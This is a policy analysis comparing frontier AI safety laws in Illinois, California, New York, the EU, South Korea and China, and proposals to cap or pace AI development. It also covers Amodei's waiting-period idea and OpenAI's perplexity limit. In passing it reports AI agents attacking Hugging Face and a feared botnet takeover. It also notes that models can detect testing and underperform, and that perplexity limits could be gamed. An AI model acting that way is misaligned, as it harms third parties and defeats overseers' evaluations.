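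Most of SB 315 follows earlier frontier AI laws. The text passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. As in New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. Illinois also brings back whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only the Attorney General can seek fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

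The Senate's text went back to California's wording for the safety framework, under which a developer describes how it "approaches" each topic. The text left out the requirement of detail that Bores and Gounardes had bargained for.

The new element is the audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond the other states' laws. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the duties on frameworks and transparency. Under the Senate's text, the audit works as follows:

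1. The company chooses an auditor with relevant experience. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
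3. The auditor writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

If a company's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, and the company cuts the testing to four days because a competitor is about to launch, it violates SB 53. But the Attorney General may never find out. An auditor who reads the internal records should notice the shortened testing and must report it if the deviation is material. Audits therefore address a common criticism of SB 53, that nobody systematically checks whether companies follow their published frameworks.

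The company still writes its own standard, as under SB 53, so the auditor would have little to report if the company had promised only "appropriate" testing. The audit could even discourage specific promises, because those are the ones an auditor can catch a company breaking.

The company also selects and pays its own auditor, as in financial auditing. The ban on tying the auditor's pay to the audit's results removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

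Audits also happen only once a year and don't have to precede a release, so an auditor may find a problem with a model that has been on sale for months. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have required an auditor's certificate before release, starting in 2028. Illinois's much weaker requirement begins the same year. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 11 times larger in January 2028 than when Pritzker signed the law.

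The Senate's text protects the audit requirement by letting developers comply with suitable federal rules instead of the Illinois act only if those rules also require independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. New York's similar provision covers only incident reporting.

| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 |
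| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Emergency reports | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership disclosure and fee | No | Yes | Disclosure statement and fee |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Each state wrote stricter rules on reporting or verification than the one before, with exceptions such as New York's lack of a whistleblower section. The duty to make models safe did not get stricter in the same way, and all three states leave it to the developer's own framework.

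### Neither law limits pace

The hypothetical developer planning fivefold growth could carry out its whole plan under either law. It would have to file its statements, follow and update its framework, publish a report with each new model and, in Illinois, give the auditor access.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that happens, the laws will cover many more models without slowing their development, whereas a cap at 10^26 operations would have made all of them illegal.

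New York's new office couldn't use its rulemaking to limit pace either, because its rules have to implement the statute, and no provision of the statute concerns the growth of compute or capabilities. The office could conceivably charge higher fees to companies that train larger models, since large developers pay the fee in pro rata shares and the statute doesn't specify what the shares are based on. But the fee wouldn't do much to slow them, because it only has to cover the cost of administering the law, which is tiny next to the cost of a frontier training run.

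Even the stronger versions of the RAISE Act didn't limit the pace of development. The bar on deployment was unusually broad because it covered much internal use, and it could have delayed a company that didn't know how to make a model safe. But a company with adequate safeguards could have moved as fast as it liked. The March 2025 bill imposed a duty before training began, but it required only a published protocol. Gounardes compared the bill to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini", and the comparison fits because seatbelts don't limit a car's speed. Hochul's rewrite therefore helps explain why New York has no binding safety standard for releases, but not why it has no limit on pace, since the sponsors hadn't proposed one.

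The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a competing proposal that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have moved the law in the opposite direction from audits by shielding developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. In return, developers would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

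## Proposals that would have limited pace, from the 2023 pause letter to the SAFE AI Act

Anyone drafting the state laws could have borrowed a limit on pace from an existing proposal. Campaigners asked for a pause in training in 2023, and a consultancy working for the US State Department recommended a legal cap on training compute in 2024. But Congress never voted on either idea. The SAFE AI Act, the first federal bill to address pace directly, came out as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026.

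### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

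The pause would have limited capability directly, but nobody could have measured precisely whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so a competitor could not have known for certain whether its next model exceeded the limit. The question never had to be settled, because no leading laboratory paused and no government ordered one to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time (Amodei, 2026). He says nobody could have used the extra months well, because the models of 2023 couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

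That is a reasonable point about technical research, but the signatories also wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols, and policymakers to use it to set up capable regulators. Legislators could have used more time. Eight months after the letter, EU governments were still arguing about whether to put binding duties on model developers.

### Caps and licences in 2024 and 2025

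The clearest proposal for a cap came from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy that the State Department had commissioned to write an action plan on AI risks. The plan, published in March 2024, recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above what the leading models had used. Developers of somewhat smaller models would need the agency's permission to train and release them. The recommendations did not represent the department's policy.

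A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have fitted that description in early 2024. Grok 4's training run later used about five times as much, so it would have been illegal unless the agency had first raised the cap. California and New York later put the same threshold in their laws, but developers that cross it only have to publish documents and report incidents.

A month later the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete model bill. It would have created an agency to classify AI systems by risk and issue permits for the most dangerous class. Its provisions, according to Mowshowitz in *RTFB*, included monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers to address imminent threats. Permits do not limit pace if companies can get them as fast as they build models, but hardware monitoring would have given the government much of the information it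 needs to enforce a cap. No member of Congress is known to have introduced the bill.

Two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, got further. In September 2023 they published a framework that called for licensing advanced models, and two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. The tests would include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the results would inform a permanent framework drawn up by the Energy secretary, according to *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. The secretary would also have to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The bill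 would have commissioned a study of drastic limits, but its only immediate restriction was on releasing models that had not gone through the testing programme.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. Signatories ranged from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement set no limit on how fast companies could approach superintelligence. A regulator enforcing the ban would have to decide when a company had moved from improving an ordinary model to developing superintelligence.

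None of these proposals received a floor vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in mid-September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders to hold one on their AI bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The closest thing to a vote on pace came in May 2024, when the California Senate passed SB 1047 with a ban on starting to train dangerous models. Even that ban was conditional, because a developer could start training as soon as it had dealt with the risk.

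### How Amodei came to support a speed limit

Amodei's position changed considerably during 2026. In June he wanted something close to a release gate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous models.

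Some of the pressure to go further came from employees of the leading laboratories, who published the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in late July. Lifland and colleagues responded with a list of possible US laws, which they compiled in less than a week and called tentative. *AI 2040*, their earlier plan, had assumed that countries would coordinate before any regulated seriously at home. The group now thought it might be better to start with domestic rules.

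In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of models. He feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same motives might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as though the attack had happened to it.

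He proposed three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments would help them because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The last step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

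Amodei defined pacing rather loosely in September. He wrote that it meant making sure companies took adequate time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. A safety minimum with mandatory testing would meet that description. But he also hoped for a substantial delay, and thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

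His November essay was more definite. Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation:

1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier of AI

The first two resemble duties already in the state laws, including Illinois's future audits, and the third would give outsiders much more access than any of those laws do. Only the last two concern pace. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied with the new law.

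### Sixty to ninety days, or fourteen

The fourth principle is the most concrete. Amodei distinguishes mundane help, such as AI writing the code that filters training data, from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. A law that tried to list the forbidden kinds of help would need constant revision, and Amodei prefers a waiting period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his suggestion that it initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance future frontier models.

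A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and this discretion might matter more than the wait's initial length. A 90-day wait allows at most four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, while a one-year wait allows only one.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Even if training took no time, this would permit 26 generations a year, so the promise will not limit how often Anthropic can produce new models for the foreseeable future. In practice, it keeps researchers on the previous model for two more weeks.

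Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, calculates that this would add little delay. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and all progress stops during each wait, six waits of 14 days add 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed legal version would add 360 to 540 days. Both results are too high, because research doesn't stop when the newest model is unavailable. This is partly why Lifland's estimate for the legal version is much lower, at a median delay of about two months before AI research is fully automated.

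Häggström also objects on moral grounds that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei wants a coordinated limit so that no developer has to give up its commercial position, but a company that believed its own warnings could have chosen to wait longer than two weeks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's analysis, also found little benefit in Anthropic's separate decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks. In its model, that delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

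Investors weren't alarmed either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but shareholders would probably have reacted differently if the plan had seriously threatened the company's lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind Amodei's essays. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will lead competitors to improve theirs. He says this works best when Anthropic is at the front of the field, though he concedes that being there also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers the standard Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate" and therefore not worth the extra acceleration.

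### OpenAI's proposal and the perplexity measure

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

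This proposal sets a series of capability limits, and a company that had its safeguards ready could pass one in January and the next in February. Like a true speed limit, it needs a number that indicates how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

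perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

If the model gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity would be useful to a regulator because it is easy to measure, changes smoothly even when a model suddenly gains a new ability, and can be forecast before training starts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues, found that the logarithm of perplexity falls as a power law in training compute. With the paper's exponent of about 0.05, five times as much compute lowers that logarithm by about 8 percent. SB 1047's bar on training required developers to judge the risk of a model that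 did not exist yet. A rule based on perplexity would largely avoid this problem.

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate with OpenAI, but he had serious objections to the measure. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning.

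In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This can turn a model that writes plausible code into one that fixes a program over several hours, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, which is what perplexity measures. If a treaty or law limited only perplexity, a company at the limit would spend more on reinforcement learning, and its models would keep improving while their perplexity stayed the same. Many researchers also regard reinforcement learning as a likely source of the rule-breaking behaviour they most want to prevent, so the limit could make models more dangerous as well as failing to slow their progress.

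Companies usually try to get high test scores for their models, but a company trying to stay within a limit would want a low one. It could game the test by, for instance, training a finished model to predict the test text poorly while leaving its other abilities intact.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even relatively small GPT-3-generation models beat people at this task. Those models couldn't do most office jobs. A limit set relative to human performance would therefore start from a point that AI passed long ago, and someone would still have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability.

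### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial frontier AI bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
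|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Rule on release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Approval required first | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
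| Limit on growth | The regulator may require bounds | None | None |

The **SAFE AI Act** would empower the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to make companies "specify", and then keep to, "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the compute and other inputs that go into frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

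The clause does not set a bound itself. If CAISI never used the power, companies could grow as fast as before.

The word "specify" could also cause trouble because it suggests that a company might choose its own bound and then have to keep to it, much as California's SB 53 makes companies keep the promises in their own safety frameworks. A company that planned fivefold growth could then specify a tenfold bound. The power would have little effect unless CAISI could reject a bound as too loose or set one itself.

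Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the bills but see its timing as its biggest problem. Most measures would not take effect for 18 months, so if Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. By then, at fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs would be about 25 times bigger than when the draft came out. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Jacobs has described that authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which is different from steady control over growth.

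The sponsors did not present the bill as a way to slow AI down. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs objected that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wanted companies to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Neither they nor Beyer mentioned growth in capabilities. Targeted News Service records that the full draft followed two weeks later. At the start of December, it was still a discussion draft and no committee had voted on it.

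Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The existing system is informal. When Conner (2026) examined it in October for *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had not published its framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. A statute would at least make the rules public.

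Requiring approval before release can delay a product for months if the regulator is slow. But a company could still use an unapproved model internally to build the next one, unless the rule also covered internal use. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal deployment too, which the MONITOR Act's rule on release does not cover.

**The FRONTIER Act.** The original version dates from July 2026 and had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill that autumn, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by December, though Trahan was still talking to him about it. Without binding federal standards, officials acting under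 the revised bill would have to decide case by case whether a model was dangerous enough to block, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three and the furthest from a limit on pace.

All of these bills depend on a regulator that can keep up. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release, but the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The requirement therefore works only if CAISI has enough staff to finish on time. The same analysis suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. A limit on growth would require even more staff, because officials would have to track each company's progress between releases.

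### Can a statute define growth in capabilities?

"Growth in capabilities" has no natural unit. A model can become much better at mathematics in a year while its writing hardly changes. To enforce a limit, a regulator would have to choose a measure, and the available ones fail in different ways.

One candidate is the length of task a model can complete. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures this by estimating how long a skilled person needs for tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A law could in principle limit growth to one doubling a year.

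But the estimates are imprecise. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95 percent range from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. Under the one-doubling rule, a successor a year later would be allowed up to about 4 hours 35 minutes. If the regulator measured that successor at 6 hours, with a similar margin of error, the true figure could be 3 hours, well within the limit, and the company would argue this in court. The comparison between the two models is somewhat more reliable than either estimate alone, because the models attempt the same tasks and the estimates share some of the error. Still, a limit of one doubling is hard to enforce when the range for a single model spans about two doublings.

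Any fixed set of tasks also stops distinguishing between models once they can do nearly all of them. The regulator would have to replace the tasks and decide how scores on the old set relate to scores on the new one. Companies would have a reason to hide their models' abilities, which is easier than faking them. A developer can put little effort into finding the instructions or tools that bring out a model's best performance. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and underperform without the developer intending it.

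Inputs such as training compute are much easier to measure, and the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI choose them for this kind of rule. The weakness, as with any cap on compute, is that capabilities can grow while inputs stay the same.

A cap on the largest run would also miss most of the computing that goes into finding better training methods. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments, not on the final training runs of models it released. CAISI could cap all research compute, but then it would have to check which work counted as research. A company could label an experiment as customer service, or train a model on logs from its product and call that maintenance.

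A waiting period needs the least measurement, which is probably why it has attracted the most detailed proposal. Evaluators only have to know when a model finished training and whether researchers used it during the next 60 or 90 days. They could check both in computer logs if they had the access that Amodei proposes. His condition that the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" is harder to apply. If the law compared each model with the previous one, a company could release ten upgrades, each 3 percent better by some agreed measure. None would look significant, but together they would improve the model by about 34 percent. The law could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

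It would also need to define when training ends, because companies keep training models after the main run and can try out unfinished versions along the way. If the 60-day wait started only after all training ended, researchers might use a nearly finished version for months beforehand and still comply. If it started at the end of the main run, a company could spend the 60 days improving the model and have a much stronger one ready for research on day 61. A workable statute would probably have to cover intermediate versions and restart the wait after a large enough improvement, which would bring back a milder form of the measurement problem.

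"Meaningful human oversight" is also hard to define because a person can approve every change an AI researcher makes without having time to review them properly. If the AI makes 2,000 changes a day, a single reviewer working an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each one. A regulator could require reviewers to explain a sample of the changes, or limit how many each reviewer may approve. The limit would slow research directly.

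A statute could set an enforceable limit on pace if legislators accepted a crude one, based on compute or waiting times. Either would miss some progress and hold back some harmless work, but the measures available in 2026 don't allow a precise limit on capability itself. Congress could leave the choice of limit to an agency, as it lets the Environmental Protection Agency set and revise permitted concentrations of air pollutants. The SAFE AI Act would also leave the choice to an agency. Legislators in California and New York had already voted for prohibitions on "unreasonable risk", which is at least as hard to measure as growth in capability, so imprecision alone doesn't explain why they never voted on a limit on pace.

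### The objection from open-weight models

Some critics think these proposals go much too far, particularly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Gladstone's plan recommended that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Licensing could have a similar effect without an explicit ban. A developer that publishes its weights can't supervise users or withdraw the model later, so it might never qualify for a license that required either.

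Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail and would concentrate power in the companies that kept access to the best ones. He preferred to regulate what people do with models. In a statement organised by Mozilla later that year, researchers including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

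Their argument is strongest against permits that only a large company could afford, and weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, which would constrain the leading developers first. The best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so a cap could even help open-weight models catch up.

A waiting period is hard to apply to open models. If a company published the weights of a new frontier model as soon as training ended, any laboratory in the world could immediately use it for AI research. Legislators could forbid publication until the wait was over, which would delay open releases by two or three months but not prevent them. Or they could apply the wait to everyone who uses the model, but the regulator would then have to monitor thousands of companies and universities instead of five laboratories.

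The SAFE AI Act's liability rule may worry open developers more. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Unlike a company that runs its own model, one that has published the weights cannot monitor the model or shut it down, and a user may have removed the safeguards before the model did any harm. Developers could respond by keeping their weights private, even though the law would not require it.

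## What the enacted laws share, and the company practices they copied

The European Union, three US states, South Korea and China all have binding rules that apply to powerful AI models. The rules differ in who sets the standard, who checks compliance and what the penalties are. None of them limits how fast capabilities or training compute may grow.

| Law | Trigger | Who writes the standard | What companies publish | Who checks | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty | Bound on growth |
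|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Law sets four duties; developer sets its own risk tiers | Summaries, in limited cases | AI Office | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; main duties also need $500 million in revenue | Developer | Safety framework, transparency reports | Attorney General, after the fact | None | $1 million | None |
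| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Developer, "in detail" | Same as California | New state office; Attorney General | Only over missing filings or fees | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Developer | Same, plus audit reports | Yearly auditor from 2028; Attorney General | Only over missing filings or fees | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
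| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria | Law sets duties; developer writes its risk plan | No framework; reports go to the ministry | Science ministry | Orders to stop or correct a violation | 30 million won | None |
| China, generative AI rules | Public services that could sway opinion | Government | No framework; assessments go to officials | Cyberspace regulator | Filing before launch, in practice; suspension | Mostly set by other laws | None |

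Penalties vary the most. A company with $40 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion in the EU under the European Commission's *Article 101*, $3 million for a repeat violation in New York, and about $20,000 in South Korea.

The EU also asks for less public disclosure than California does. Under its Code of Practice, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the market. CSET (2025) criticised this for limiting public scrutiny.

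### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials described its safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). That is true only if we exclude the EU, whose duties had already applied for more than five months.

Much of the Korean Act concerns uses of AI. It lists "high-impact" areas such as drinking water, medical devices and loan assessments, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Article 32 contains the rules for powerful models, and a system can fall under both sets of rules, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes. If a system's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, the company may have to write a risk management plan for the system's whole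 life, protect users and report to the ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The draft decree added criteria set by the science minister, as Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes, so crossing the compute threshold alone might not trigger these duties.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the ministry deliberately kept the law's reach as narrow as possible. The law's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and the ministry declined to add to the list of high-impact uses. Much like the American laws, it sets a small safety minimum and a reporting duty.

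China's rules have a different purpose. Article 17 of its 2023 measures on generative AI, in CYRILLA's translation, requires security assessments and algorithm filings for services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization". This applies regardless of model size, so a small public chatbot can need a filing when a huge model in a laboratory does not. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* requires companies to submit an assessment report with the filing, and defines "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly through 29 types of risk.

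The Chinese government therefore writes the standard, and its officials decide whether a service has met it. In practice, this is the closest thing in the table to a general release gate. But the measures exclude research and internal systems that don't serve the public. A Chinese laboratory could multiply its training compute by ten and use the resulting model to build the next one without filing anything under these rules.

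### How company practice became law

Governments got safety promises from AI companies before they passed laws. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies promised to test models before release with outside help, protect unreleased weights, and publish what their models could and could not do.

Anthropic published the first full safety framework that September. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and listed safeguards for each level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

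Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to promise frameworks of this kind. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to manage risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open about it. They were to define which risks they considered intolerable and publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025.

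Twenty-seven governments and the EU also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable risk, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. If they had finished them, legislators could have put the thresholds into law. Instead, the EU's Code and the three state laws have each developer set its own.

Most of the leading Western companies produced frameworks. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

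California's legislators said they were building on these documents. The findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that the major developers have "already voluntarily" made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". They add that not every developer reports consistently or fully enough, so reporting should be mandatory and standardised. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this finding almost word for word. This shows that New York copied California, and is weak evidence that its legislators reached the same view independently.

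The EU drew on company practices mostly in the Code of Practice. It reached political agreement on the Act's four duties in December 2023, about ten days before OpenAI published its framework, and Parliament had proposed binding duties that June, before even Anthropic had a framework. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter with six vice chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Code came later than the Act's duties, so they had several companies' frameworks to work from.

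By November 2025 the documents overlapped enough for the research group METR (2025) to write a single model framework from the Code, the common elements of company policies, and SB 53.

### What the laws copied

The transparency report is the requirement that most closely matches what companies already did. Developers were already publishing "system cards", reports that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. SB 53 accepts a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so a company that already wrote thorough system cards had little new to do.

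The ten topics of the state frameworks also follow earlier promises. They include capability thresholds, the safeguards that apply at each one, outside assessment, and security for "unreleased model weights", which was one of the White House commitments. The first topic is how the developer incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This makes the industry's own habits a legal reference point, which can rise or fall without a legislative vote as the leading companies become more or less careful.

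Other provisions go well beyond what companies were doing:

- A voluntary framework costs a company only embarrassment if it breaks its word. All three states can fine a large developer for departing from its own framework.
- Companies had no general duty to report incidents to a state government by a deadline, or to send regular summaries of the risks from models used internally.
- Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois cuts against some earlier practice. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company.
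- Illinois requires yearly audits. Anthropic had already promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but this was far from standard. The audits check companies against "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes furthest. CSET judged that it far exceeded industry practice, because hardly any company had defined what level of risk it would accept and fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantial tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. Signatories accept that they will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. METR notes that the Code defines the state of the art as going "beyond best practice", so a company can't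 comply just by matching its peers.

Companies have since started copying the laws. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked. In July the Code made harmful manipulation one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and in September Google DeepMind added it to its own framework. Crowell & Moring describe another company that designed its voluntary governance framework expressly to match the three state laws.

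### What happened to the promises to pause

In the early frameworks, companies committed to halt development if they could not control the risks, which is stronger than a duty to describe precautions. Anthropic's 2023 policy meant the company would pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. OpenAI said in its framework that it would not continue developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. At Seoul, all sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

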